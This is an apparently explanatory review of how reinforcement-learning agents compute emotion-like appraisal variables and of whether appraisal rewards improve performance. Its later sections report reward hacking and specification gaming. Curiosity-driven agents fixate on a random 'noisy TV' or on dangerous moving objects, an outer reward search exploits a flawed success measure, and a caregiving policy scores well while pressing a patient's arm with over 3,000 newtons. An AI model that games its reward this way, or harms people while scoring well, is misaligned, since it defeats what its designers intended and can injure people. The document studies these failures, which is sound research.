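Some of the correlations are also weaker in experiments. Yeo and Ong found that 75% of the links that theorists had predicted between appraisals and emotions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. Most of the underlying studies were correlational, but Yeo and Ong also compared them with the few experimental ones. Anger's correlation with goal relevance was 0.32 in correlational studies and roughly zero in five experimental ones. Its correlation with the ability to solve the problem went from −0.31 to roughly zero. Its correlation with blaming somebody else was 0.40 in the correlational studies and about 0.3 in the experimental ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

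These comparisons are only weak evidence against a causal role because they include only a few experiments. Some studies in the sample also manipulated the emotion and then measured the appraisal, which tests whether emotions cause appraisals rather than the reverse.

Parkinson does not dispute that changing appraisal-related information can change emotional responses, but questions whether emotions always, or even usually, arise that way. Sudden noises produce bodily responses by reflex, physical effort raises the heart rate, and people mimic each other's faces and pick up enthusiasm from those they work with. An appraisal might come before the emotion, develop alongside it, follow it, or never occur. For example, a tired person who has been struggling with a stiff drawer may be tense and scowling before noticing anything to be angry about.

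Appraisal theorists could accept that appraisal is one cause of emotion among several. Parkinson thinks the only real drawback would be a less tidy theory. Designers also could not assume that every emotional-looking action results from an appraisal, in a person or in a machine that imitates one.

### Two rival accounts

In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory, people construct an emotion when they interpret sensations from inside the body using a concept such as "fear" or "excitement". The same racing heart could become either emotion, depending on the concept. If Barrett is right, we have no reason to expect each emotion to have a fixed signature.

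The physical evidence fits this view fairly well. Scherer and Moors discuss a review of 134 articles on how emotions affect heart, skin and breathing measures. Only heart rate and breathing rate, out of 36 measures, showed stable effects. These mostly separated high-arousal emotions such as anger and fear from low-arousal ones such as sadness, and did not distinguish anger from fear.

Appraisal theorists have two replies. The first is that a person can only interpret a sensation that is already there, so the racing heart still needs a cause. The second is that researchers were looking for signatures of the wrong thing. Scherer and Moors suggest that the body's response depends on what the person is preparing to do and how urgently, so that heart rate rises as a threat gets closer. They treat naming the emotion as a later, optional step. Their view of naming is close to Barrett's, since both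 deny that each emotion word corresponds to one fixed bodily state.

The other rival theory comes from Moors, who had earlier helped refine appraisal theory. *Demystifying Emotions* questions the notion of emotion itself and argues that all behaviour and feeling is grounded in striving for goals. In this goal-directed theory, what a person tends to do depends largely on the expected utility of each action, meaning how good its likely results are for that person. Someone who is insulted might shout back if shouting seems likely to win them some respect, and walk away if it doesn't.

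Some experiments on aggression support this. According to Scherer and Moors, giving people more ways to control an unpleasant outcome sometimes makes them escape instead of attack. In older experiments, participants kept responding aggressively as long as doing so saved them from losing points, and stopped when it no longer did. A rule that high control leads to attack would not predict either result.

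An appraisal theorist could object that expected utility depends on whether an outcome suits the person's goals and whether they can bring it about, which appraisal theory calls congruence and control. That seems right, but the two theories still suggest different designs. A robot built on appraisal theory might have one coping reading for the locked door, while one built on the goal-directed theory would have separate estimates for calling reception, waiting and trying the side entrance. In the second robot, changing an overall coping reading would have no effect unless it changed one of those estimates. Many reinforcement-learning agents already work roughly like the second robot, since they learn a value for each action.

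### Which objections apply to a machine

The claim that appraisals explain human emotion and the claim that appraisal variables help in a machine need separate evidence. A variable that recorded whether a robot had a way past a door could be useful even if appraisals played no part in human fear. If appraisals did cause every human emotion, a badly computed copy of them could still be useless.

Recollection is mostly not a problem for a machine, because a robot can log its coping reading as it computes it. The log also shows whether the reading came before or after the action. Recollection becomes a problem again when a language model describes its own state in words. Zajonc's point still partly applies, because a robot with a bumper wired directly to its brakes will stop before it has appraised anything, so no appraisal reading can explain the stop.

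It also doesn't matter much whether the robot's state counts as an emotion, or whether human fear has a bodily signature. But if Barrett is right, designers have no fixed human pattern to copy when they label a set of readings "fear", which is a reason to show observers the separate readings.

The vagueness of the concepts is a bigger problem. Scherer and Moors distinguish the control a person had in bringing about an event from the control they expect to have over what happens next. A robot that has locked a door by mistake and cannot reopen it had plenty of control over causing the event but has none over what follows. An engineer writing a formula has to choose one meaning, but another engineer may choose differently and give the variable the same name.

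The lists of appraisals also differ greatly in length. Smith and Ellsworth found six dimensions, Scherer used eight questions in place of sixteen more detailed checks, and Yeo and Ong counted 47 distinct appraisals in the literature. *A Multiple Method Analysis of Appraisal-Emotion Relationships* examined sympathy, anger and guilt, and found that the appraisals that seemed most characteristic of an emotion varied with the method and with the kind of relationship the researchers tested for.

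A robot's list of appraisals limits what people can learn from it, even though the list doesn't need to be the correct human one. If the list leaves out responsibility, people can't use it to see that the robot blames the receptionist for the locked door. When Scherer cut the number of questions from seven to four, the classifier's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 32.2%.

The doubt about causes also applies to robots, and it is the most serious one for anyone who hopes to correct a robot through its appraisals. It is much easier to settle in a robot than in a person. An engineer can send the robot to the same door twice, with the same map, battery level and parcel, and change only the coping reading. If the robot behaves differently, the reading has a causal role, at least at that door. The experiments on control give a reason to vary the robot's history as well, because a robot that has just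 encountered its first locked door may respond to "cannot cope" quite differently from one that has encountered twenty.

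## How is an appraisal calculated in an agent that learns?

To change a robot's coping reading, an engineer first needs a formula that produces one. EMA could search for an action that would help because its designers had written the possible actions and their effects into its model. An agent that learns by trial and error has much less to start with: a record of where it has been, estimates of value, probabilities for its next action and errors in its predictions. Some agents also learn a model of what each action leads to. Designers calculate appraisal variables from this information.

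Moerland and colleagues write the general form of an appraisal as ζ = f(g, M), where ζ is the appraisal variable, g is the agent's history and M is its model of the world. Because f does not depend on the details of any particular environment, a designer can use the same formula in an office building or a maze.

### Counting visits

The agent that Sequeira, Melo and Paiva built in 2011 has four appraisal variables. In simplified form, they are:

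- Novelty = λⁿ, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a place and λ (lambda) is a decay rate between 0 and 1.
- Relevance = 1 / (1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal.
- Control = 1 − novelty.
- Valence is the ratio of the current reward to the value the agent has learned to expect.

With a decay rate of 0.8, a place the robot has never visited has a novelty of 1 and a control of 0. After three visits the two are about equal, and after ten visits novelty is 0.11 and control is 0.89. (The 0.8 is only an illustration. The 2011 paper requires a rate below 1 but lists 1.0001 in its settings, which would make novelty creep upwards with every visit.)

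The control formula is presumably based on the idea that agents learn to handle places they know. That may often be true, but control calculated this way adds no information beyond novelty. Suppose a designer adds 0.5 × novelty and 0.2 × control to the reward. The sum is 0.2 + 0.3 × novelty, which is a constant plus a smaller bonus for novelty. Someone reading the weights might think the agent likes being in control, but it gets more reward by leaving places where its control is high.

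### Six formulas from one agent

Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed (2024), in *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. It computes six appraisals at every step. These are the versions in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which corrects some details:

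| Variable | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 − (m − 1) / (2(w − 1)), kept between 0 and 1 | m: squares to the goal, moving along rows and columns; w: width of the grid |
| Congruence | 1 − s / D | s: straight-line distance to the goal; D: greatest distance at which the goal can be in view |
| Certainty | 1 − H / (1 + H) | H: entropy, or how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions |
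| Novelty | K / (1 + K) | K: divergence, or how far those probabilities are from equal |
| Coping potential | 1 − k / (n + ε) | k: threats in view; n: all threats; ε: a tiny number that prevents division by zero |
| Anticipation | 1 − min(e, 1) | e: size of the error in the reward the agent predicted |

Relevance and congruence both measure how close the agent is to its goal. Suppose the delivery robot is on a 10-by-10 grid, one square from the recipient, and finds the last door locked. Its relevance is 1 and its congruence is about 0.87. The relevance value is sensible, but congruence should be lower when the door is locked, and here it is the same as it would be with the door open.

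The goal's position in these two formulas comes from the environment. If the robot had learned to head for its charger instead of the recipient, both readings would still track its distance from the recipient. The agent that Sequeira's group described in 2014 instead calculates relevance from the estimated distance to the state with the highest value, according to *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019), so the reading depends on what the agent has learned to value.

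Certainty and novelty both come from the agent's action probabilities. When the agent gives its three actions equal probability, certainty is 0.48 and novelty is 0 (using natural logarithms). When it gives one action 90% and the others 5% each, certainty rises to 0.72 and novelty to 0.48. Both formulas therefore measure how decisive the agent is, which is a fair meaning for "certainty" but a strange one for "novelty". An untrained agent usually chooses almost at random, so its novelty would be close to zero even though it has never seen anything before.

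Coping potential is 1 minus the share of obstacles in view, so it depends on how many obstacles exist as well as how many the agent sees. If the agent sees one of two obstacles on the grid, its coping potential is 0.5. If it sees one of seven, its coping potential is 0.86, although it faces the same obstacle. The formula also leaves out how close the obstacle is and whether the agent can get round it. Prasad and colleagues explain the variable as the agent's confidence in carrying out its intended path. But their description of the calculation gives only the share of obstacles in view and omits the "1 minus", so anyone who built the variable from the text alone would make it rise, rather than fall, as that share increased.

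The anticipation formula in the 2024 paper, as printed, uses the signed error, so a perfect prediction gives an anticipation of 1 and a reward one point worse than predicted gives 2. The 2026 version uses the absolute value of the error, so the same shortfall gives 0.

The agent passes all six of these variables to its critic, the part that estimates value, so they also affect how it learns. In the anxiety-like agent, the penalty on low coping potential also reduces the reward at each step by a weight times (1 − coping potential). With a weight of 0.1 and a coping potential of 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 points per step.

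### One dead end, six readings

The formulas differ most for control. The survey by Moerland and colleagues compares the appraisal variables in six papers. Five include control or power, and each of the five computes control differently. They are by Sequeira's group and by Marinier and Laird, whose agents were discussed earlier, and by Williams and colleagues, Kim and Kwon, and Si and colleagues.

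Suppose the delivery robot drives into a dead-end corridor that it has visited ten times. A wall is directly in front of it. Two cleaning trolleys, which both count as threats, are moving around the building, and the robot can see one of them.

| Agent | Control is high when | At the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeira's group, 2011 | The agent has often visited this place | 0.89 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Few of the threats are in view | 0.5 |
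| Marinier and Laird | There are no obstacles | Low |
| Williams and colleagues | The agent has succeeded more often than it has failed | High, if the robot usually delivers |
| Si and colleagues | A state with a higher value is close | High, if a better corridor is one step back |
| Kim and Kwon | Choosing an action reduces uncertainty | High, if its motors respond reliably |

An inspector can't reliably tell from any one of these numbers whether the robot can get out. If someone locked a door behind the robot, the 0.89 would not change. If the trolley drove round a corner, the 0.5 would rise to 1, although the robot would be no more able to get out. The obstacle-based reading would be low in front of any wall, even one the robot could turn away from. The ratio of successes to failures is close to what Scherer and Moors call general control, and one dead end barely changes it.

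The numbers are still usable under plainer names. An inspector can trust 0.89 as a measure of familiarity and 0.5 as the share of threats out of view. But if a panel labels either number "control", the inspector will take it as a measure of control, which the formula doesn't calculate.

The definition of control doesn't determine which formula a designer should use. In the earlier paper on the challenges facing the field, Broekens gives two more formulas and considers them equally plausible. One is the difference between the values of the current situation and the next, which is meant to show how completely the agent has learned how its world works. The other is the gap between the best and worst values available next, which is meant to show how much freedom of choice the agent has. Under the second formula, a robot choosing between two equally good corridors has no control, while a robot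 choosing between a good corridor and an open lift shaft has a great deal.

Control is the clearest example of an appraisal that different agents calculate differently, but relevance is another. In the survey's comparison, some agents compute relevance from the distance to the goal and others from the temporal-difference error. For a robot one step from completing a delivery that is going exactly as predicted, relevance would be high if computed from distance and zero if computed from temporal-difference error.

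### Joy and fear as prediction errors

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, derives emotions directly from the learning process. The theory holds that all emotions are manifestations of the temporal-difference error, which for one common algorithm is:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here δ (delta) is the error and r is the reward the agent has just received. Q(s, a) is the value it had predicted for taking action a in state s, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of its next action, a′, in the next state, s′. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. A positive error is joy and a negative one is distress. Joy fades with repetition because the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns to predict its reward.

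This error fits the definition of goal congruence much better than distance does. When the robot finds the last door locked and its expected value drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the error is −0.5, but the distance-based formula still gives 0.87. Broekens matches the error to congruence in Scherer's theory. Broekens also finds counterparts in reinforcement learning for most other appraisals, but not for those about agency and norms.

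An earlier model by Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, also accounts for how unexpected the event was:

joy or distress = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) × (1 − P)

V is the value of a state, and P is the probability that the agent's action would lead to the state that followed. If the robot had put the chance of a locked door at 10%, its distress is −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. At 60%, its distress is −0.2. Hope or fear is V(s′), the value of the state the agent is now in, with negative values counting as fear. The robot at the locked door still expects 0.4 points, so it is distressed and hopeful at once.

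If fear is defined as negative value, whether an agent registers fear depends partly on where its designer sets the zero of the reward scale. Moerland and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward changes emotions computed from value but not those computed from the temporal-difference error. Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 gives a stairwell a value of −0.5, which counts as fear. If its designer adds 0.1 to every reward, every value rises by 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, and the stairwell's value becomes +0.5, which counts as hope. In a task with no fixed end, the agent's best behaviour would stay the same.

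Later versions avoid this by having the agent look ahead. *Fear and hope emerge from anticipation in model-based reinforcement learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2016) computes hope and fear from the best and worst futures that an agent simulates. In the 2018 theory, fear is a negative temporal-difference error that occurs while the agent imagines a possible future. In Broekens's example, a six-year-old son climbs rocks without fear because he doesn't imagine slipping, while his mother, holding him firmly at the edge of a ravine, is afraid because she does.

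This kind of fear requires a model of the world, so an agent without one can be distressed but not afraid. An agent also shows no fear of an outcome that its values already take fully into account, because imagining that outcome produces no further error. For example, a robot that is certain it will find the door locked would expect little reward and show no fear. A fear reading of zero may therefore mean that nothing bad lies ahead, that the robot cannot foresee a bad outcome, or that it has already adjusted to one.

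The theory rests mostly on parallels between emotions and temporal-difference errors. Both follow changes that matter to the individual, have a positive or negative sign, and affect later behaviour. These parallels are good reasons to explore the idea, but they are far from showing that the two are the same thing. The claim about *all* emotions is also easier to defend because Broekens's definition of emotion excludes surprise, rage and the startle response. Broekens doesn't claim that reinforcement-learning machines feel anything. They simulate emotions in the same way that a weather simulation simulates rain without producing any.

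### The objection that these are ordinary heuristics

Hoey and MacKinnon think that much of this work gives emotional names to standard learning techniques. They mainly criticise the 2014 agent from Sequeira's group. They argue that its reward for novelty is an ordinary exploration bonus, which makes an agent try things it has seldom tried. By then the group was measuring lack of control by Bellman error (roughly an average temporal-difference error) instead of visit counts. A reward for control therefore favours states where the agent's estimates are already accurate, which is an ordinary way of getting an agent to use what it knows. Hoey and MacKinnon make a similar complaint about Marinier and Laird's agent, whose appraisals encode things like the direction to the goal.

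Hoey and MacKinnon also describe the group's search for one reward function that would suit every task. The search returned the designer's original reward plus a small exploration bonus, which took the form of a negative reward for control and shrank as the agent learned. In reinforcement learning terms, the agent explores at first and then settles down. Describing the same agent in terms of emotion, as one that dislikes being in control, could easily mislead somebody trying to work out what it values.

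The best reply comes from the same group's experiments with genetic programming, which Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, summarise. They started with a population of agents whose reward functions used basic information such as visit counts, action values and perceived distance to a goal. The agents hunted prey on a grid, and fitness was the number of prey they caught. In each generation the researchers kept the fittest agents and altered the reward functions of the rest by mutation and crossover. Five useful signals emerged:

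- the reward the agent expects from the task for an action
- the long-term value of the action
- how good the action is compared with the best one available
- how predictable its result is
- how novel the state is

The signals were also useful in larger environments modelled on *Pac-Man*. The researchers then compared them with the main appraisal dimensions in psychology for the first time and found several correspondences. Because they had not selected the signals for resembling appraisals, this is some evidence that evaluations of this kind help agents with limited perception.

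But this reply is weaker than it looks. The signals were built from standard quantities in reinforcement learning, so the winning ones were likely to be standard quantities too. The researchers also decided for themselves, after seeing the results, which signals matched which appraisal dimensions. Those dimensions are broad enough that a measure of predictability or value was bound to match one.

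Novelty in people might be a kind of exploration bonus. If so, calling the bonus "novelty" does no harm. Such names make no difference to an engineer who only wants a better learner, but they matter a great deal to an inspector, who has to infer what an agent is doing from words like "control" and will read into them everything they mean in people.

### What would justify a label

Jacobs and colleagues propose that an emotion label is valid to the extent that the signal it names behaves like that emotion in humans and animals. In their simulated maze, joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy faded when the agent kept receiving the same reward, fear faded over time, and joy and distress became stronger when actions had more random results. They could not confirm another prediction, that lower expectations would reduce hope and make joy or distress more intense.

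Broekens calls for shared benchmarks that each specify a task, the emotion that should appear, and some change known to affect that emotion in people. For example, an agent learning to walk along a slippery slope should show less fear after each successful crossing.

In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, a neural network found eight emotional patterns in an agent's unlabelled experience. People rated the patterns for pleasure, arousal and dominance, and their ratings agreed closely with each other and with findings in psychology.

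These tests check whether a signal looks like an emotion. That is the right standard for a model of emotion or a lifelike character, but an inspector needs a coping reading to predict what the agent can do. A signal could rise and fall as coping does in people without showing whether this robot can get out of this corridor.

This would be fairly easy to test in a robot. An engineer could put the robot in 200 different situations, record its coping reading before it moves, and count how often it reaches the recipient within five minutes. If the reading is meant as a probability, the robot should succeed in about 90% of the cases where the reading is 0.9. If the reading is only a score, the robot should at least succeed more often at 0.9 than at 0.5.

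The sample should include cases where the robot's familiarity with a place doesn't match what it can do there, because a formula that looks good in ordinary use could fail badly on them. If someone has just blocked both ends of a well-known corridor, visit-based control would still be 0.89, though the robot cannot leave. Visit-based control would be 0 in a corridor the robot has never seen, even if it could drive straight through an open door at the far end.

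The engineer would also have to distinguish what the robot can do from what it tends to do. A robot that has learned to wait at locked doors will fail the test even when there is a clear route behind it. Giving it a large extra reward for getting out, or letting a route planner steer it, would show whether it could have succeeded. If it then gets out easily, the low coping reading correctly predicted its habitual behavior but underestimated its abilities.

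## Do agents perform better when appraisals are part of their reward?

Adding a variable called "control" to an agent's reward might help the agent do its job even if the variable actually measures familiarity. Appraisal rewards helped in several small experiments, with gains ranging from barely noticeable to enormous. In each case the researchers first searched for the weights that worked best, so the gains come from the search as well as the appraisals.

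### Rewarding something other than the goal

Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a limited agent can often achieve more of its designer's goal when its reward differs from that goal.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a building it doesn't know and earns 1 point per delivery and nothing else. Until it happens to reach the right office, it earns zero in every corridor, so its reward doesn't encourage it to look somewhere new. A small bonus for entering corridors it hasn't visited recently would make it search. It would then deliver more parcels, even though the designer doesn't care which corridors it visits.

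Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as:

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the full history of an agent that learns with that reward, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over many lifetimes and all the environments where the designer wants the agent to do well. The formula describes one search inside another. In the outer search, the designer (or evolution, in nature) tries reward functions and keeps the one that leads to the highest average fitness. In the inner search, the agent learns to maximise whichever reward it has.

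Rewarding an agent only for fitness doesn't always teach it the best behaviour. It would eventually learn that behaviour with a long enough life, adequate perception and a good enough learning algorithm, but real agents often run out of time first or can't perceive what they need.

Shaping rewards, an earlier tool in reinforcement learning, speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues point out that this is little use to an agent that can't reach the best behaviour anyway. Their extra rewards instead change what the agent is trying to do. This matters to anyone inspecting the agent, because the change is permanent and remains after the agent has learned its task.

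One of their experiments shows this clearly. An agent looked for worms in a 3-by-3 grid of dead-end corridors. It couldn't see a worm unless it was in the same square, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned using a learned model that took no account of where it had already looked, so it kept expecting food in places where it had found some before. The researchers gave it a reward for eating plus a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. These are the averages over 200 environments and lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

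| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best weights found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best agent ate about seven times as many worms as one that wandered at random, which is a large gain. It ate about 376 times as many as the agent rewarded only for eating, but that agent is a very weak baseline, since the random agent easily beat it.

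In another experiment, food was hidden in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat in the very next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty when it opened a box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05), so the agent "played" with empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat enough. The outer search rejected these functions because it counted food, though they would have scored higher if it had counted open boxes.

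### Appraisals as the extra reward

In 2011, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva applied this framework to novelty, relevance, control and valence, using the formulas described earlier. They tested agents in four simulated foraging scenarios, with 100 trials of 100,000 steps each, and optimised the weights for fitness.

Appraisal rewards can improve performance greatly in one environment and hardly at all in another. In the Exploration scenario, the agent with appraisal rewards reached an average fitness of 1,902.2, about 14 times the 135.9 reached by an agent that pursued only the task reward. In the Different rewards scenario, the figures were 87,925.7 and 87,890.8, a gain of 0.04%.

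Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, report a similar advantage in other foraging scenarios, again with optimised weights. They think the appraisals help mainly by making up for what the agents can't perceive, which fits the worm experiment well.

However, an agent with optimised appraisal weights is very unlikely to do worse than one with the plain task reward. If the search can set every appraisal weight to zero, the plain reward is one of the candidates, so the best candidate can't have lower expected fitness. Singh and colleagues make this point about their own framework. We therefore learn very little from the fact that the appraisal agents came out ahead, and more from the size of their lead.

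Even a large performance gain doesn't show that the appraisals caused it. The worm-eating agent improved because of a simple recency bonus, and its reward included no appraisals of relevance, valence or control. To show that appraisals were responsible, researchers would have to compare them with an equal number of other reward signals, tuned with the same amount of search, and use a stronger baseline than an agent that gets stuck.

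### Signals that evolved without appraisal theory

The same group's genetic-programming study comes closer to a fair test, because its search didn't start from appraisals. One of the five signals the search produced is the agent's estimate of the task reward, so Sequeira and colleagues count only four as new.

In the larger *Pac-Man* worlds, the agent's reward was a weighted sum of all five signals, and the researchers sampled many sets of weights to find good ones. The agent performed better with the resulting rewards than with the task reward alone. This is reasonable evidence that the signals are useful beyond the tasks that produced them. But the researchers searched for new weights in the new worlds, so the result doesn't show that a reward tuned in one world will work in another. The sum also included the task reward again, which gave the best weighted sum the same built-in advantage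 as before.

The comparison with psychology is weaker evidence, because the appraisal dimensions are so broad. Sequeira and colleagues used five: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and a social dimension. The evolved novelty signal clearly fits the first, although it came out negative and so actually measures familiarity. The long-term value of an action and its advantage over the alternatives could each count as either pleasantness or motivation. Predictability could count as coping if knowing what your actions will do is a form of power, and otherwise as novelty. None of the five signals concerns other agents or norms, so the social dimension has no obvious match.

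A stricter test would be to mix the winning signals with losing ones from the same evolutionary runs and ask psychologists to match them to appraisal dimensions without knowing which had won. If the winners matched more often than the losers, that would be evidence that useful signals tend to resemble appraisals. If both matched equally often, the resemblance would come from the breadth of the dimensions.

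### Later searches for rewards

Most of this work used tiny worlds and simple learning algorithms. The closest recent test uses a standard deep-learning algorithm, though its rewards are generic drives rather than appraisals. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. In addition to the task reward, each agent had four "needs", which it could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or operating a door or box. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 versions of these needs on two tasks. Metoyer then tested the best versions on a third task that neither search had used.

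On that third task, scores (the average success rate over the whole of training) were:

- 0.768 for a reward designed by hand
- 0.457 for the winner of the evolutionary search
- 0.298 for the winner of the random search
- 0.064 for a simple novelty bonus
- 0.004 for the task reward alone

The searches had not used this task, so the result is better evidence than another win on the training tasks would have been. But the best reward was hand-designed, and its designer had specified that picking up the key and opening the locked door mattered. It solved the task in all 20 runs, while the evolutionary winner solved it in 4. The task-specific events may not explain the whole difference, because the hand-designed reward's need for opening doors also kept growing back. On one of the training tasks, where the hand-designed reward used generic events, it scored 0.073, against 0.349 for the evolutionary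 winner.

Metoyer also found that a reward's score during the search can be a poor estimate of how well it works. The three best candidates from the evolutionary search all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when retrained with fresh random seeds. The search might have picked candidates that were partly lucky, but luck alone doesn't explain why the three best from the random search all scored higher on retraining. The winner of the evolutionary search also failed badly once its agent had a shortcut for satisfying its needs.

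Researchers have scaled the outer search much further by having language models write the reward functions as code. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes the same goal of fixing the measure of success and varying the reward. The search takes a lot of computation because testing each candidate means training an agent with it. On seven simulated tasks for robot hands, 77% of 684 candidates neither beat the best one so far nor contributed to a later attempt.

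A larger search also makes flaws in the measure of success matter more. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods on simulated robots. Nine of the trained policies for a humanoid robot scored above 75% on the benchmark's measure, but human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. In a caregiving task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, both co-authors, but the harm in the second result is clear without a larger panel. The optimal-reward framework assumes that F(h) is what the designer really wants. In practice it's usually another proxy, and an outer search will exploit its flaws too.

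Nobody seems to have published a comparable large-scale test of appraisal rewards. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes an appraisal in the reward of its anxiety-like agent, but the purpose was to imitate a disorder, not to improve performance. The evidence that appraisals help as rewards therefore still comes mostly from work done well before 2025 on foraging agents in small simulated worlds.

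### What the weights mean

The weights in an appraisal reward can be a misleading guide to what the agent values. Suppose an agent has a weight of 0.40 on novelty and 0.20 on control. The 2011 design defines control as 1 − novelty, so, as in the earlier example, the two terms reduce to 0.20 + 0.20 × novelty. In a task that never ends, the constant can't change which behaviour is best, so the agent has only one preference here, for novelty, at half the stated strength.

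That preference depends only on the difference between the two weights. If the rest of the reward is unchanged, agents with weights of 0.20 and 0, or 0.10 and −0.10, have the same best behaviour as the first agent. An inspector who took the weights at face value would conclude that the first agent likes control, the one with a weight of 0 is indifferent to it, and the one with a weight of −0.10 dislikes it.

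The constant does matter in two situations. If the task can end, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging it. Suppose a robot gets 0.20 per step and can end the task by making a delivery worth 1 point. With a discount of 0.9, driving around forever is worth 0.20 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 points, so the robot does better by never delivering. The constant can also affect how an agent explores early in its life. In the box experiment, the best of the rewards based only on eating was slightly negative whenever the agent was hungry. Estimates for untried actions started near zero, so those actions looked better than the ones the agent had tried, which encouraged it to explore. A positive constant can discourage exploration.

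This exact algebra applies only when control is defined as 1 − novelty, which the group later changed. But weights can be misleading without any such overlap. These are the weights that Metoyer's two searches settled on:

| Need | Evolutionary search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a new view | 0.554 | 0.368 |
| Picking something up | 0.632 | 0.039 |
| Dropping something | 0.966 | −0.106 |
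| Operating a door or box | 0.406 | 0.399 |

The first agent's weights reward dropping things more than anything else, while the second's slightly penalize it. Yet Metoyer found no statistically significant advantage for the first agent on either of the tasks used in the search. Many different sets of weights can apparently work for the same task, and the search returns just one of them.

The weights do reflect something true about the agent. The worm-eating agent weighted its bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and it kept moving on to places it hadn't tried lately. But its designers wanted it only to eat worms. They ended up with that ratio because the agent couldn't see worms from a distance and its model took no account of where it had looked. With better eyesight or a better memory, the best weight on the bonus would presumably have been much smaller, even though the designers'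 goal was the same.

The delivery robot's novelty weight has the same ambiguity. If a search tuned the weight in a building where recipients are hard to find, it may suit that building. In a building where the robot already knows every office, the same weight will keep sending it down corridors where nobody is waiting for a parcel. An inspector who reads 0.20 from the reward function can tell that the robot gets a bonus for novelty, but not whether its designers wanted it to explore or only to deliver. To find that out, the inspector would have to look at the buildings the designers used in the search and at what they counted as success.

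## How can an agent game a reward for novelty, relevance or coping potential?

An agent that moves to a new world may find an easier way to earn the same bonus, as Metoyer's evolutionary winner did when it had a shortcut. The shortcuts differ between appraisal variables. Researchers have done by far the most experiments on novelty, because curiosity bonuses have had this problem since Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first ones in 1991. The evidence for relevance, coping potential and goal congruence comes mostly from arithmetic and theorems.

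### Novelty: the noisy TV

Many curiosity bonuses equal the agent's prediction error, which is the gap between what its model predicts it will observe next and what it observes. The error normally shrinks as a place becomes familiar, so the agent moves on. But some errors never shrink, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict every leaf's movement, so the agent would stay curious about the tree forever. Bonuses based on visit counts have the same weakness if every new arrangement of leaves counts as a new state.

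In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simulated television. Their agent started in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from a goal worth 1 point. With only that reward, it never found the goal. With an added curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

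The same thing can happen in an environment without a TV. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare. An agent with a prediction-error bonus scored 400, while one without it scored 2,497. The agent with the bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in after its next step.

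An alternative, random network distillation (RND), changes what the agent has to predict. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones. The same observation always produces the same list, so chance doesn't affect what the second network has to predict. The RND agent scored 8,152, above the human average of 4,753.

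However, an agent trained with the RND bonus often started interacting with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. For example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. A delivery robot with this bonus might be drawn to the edge of a loading bay for the same reason.

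RND also fails if the observations themselves are random. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) used a 30-by-30 grid where each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture, and in the other half the picture is random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the error of the agent's model on the half it could learn was 7.11 with a raw prediction-error bonus and 6.84 with RND applied to the pictures, compared with only 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

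A model that guessed a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. The agent with the raw bonus had therefore learned practically nothing about the learnable half. When the researchers applied RND to the agent's location instead of the pictures, the error fell to 2.22. So a designer who wants to reward novelty has to decide whether to reward new locations or new pictures.

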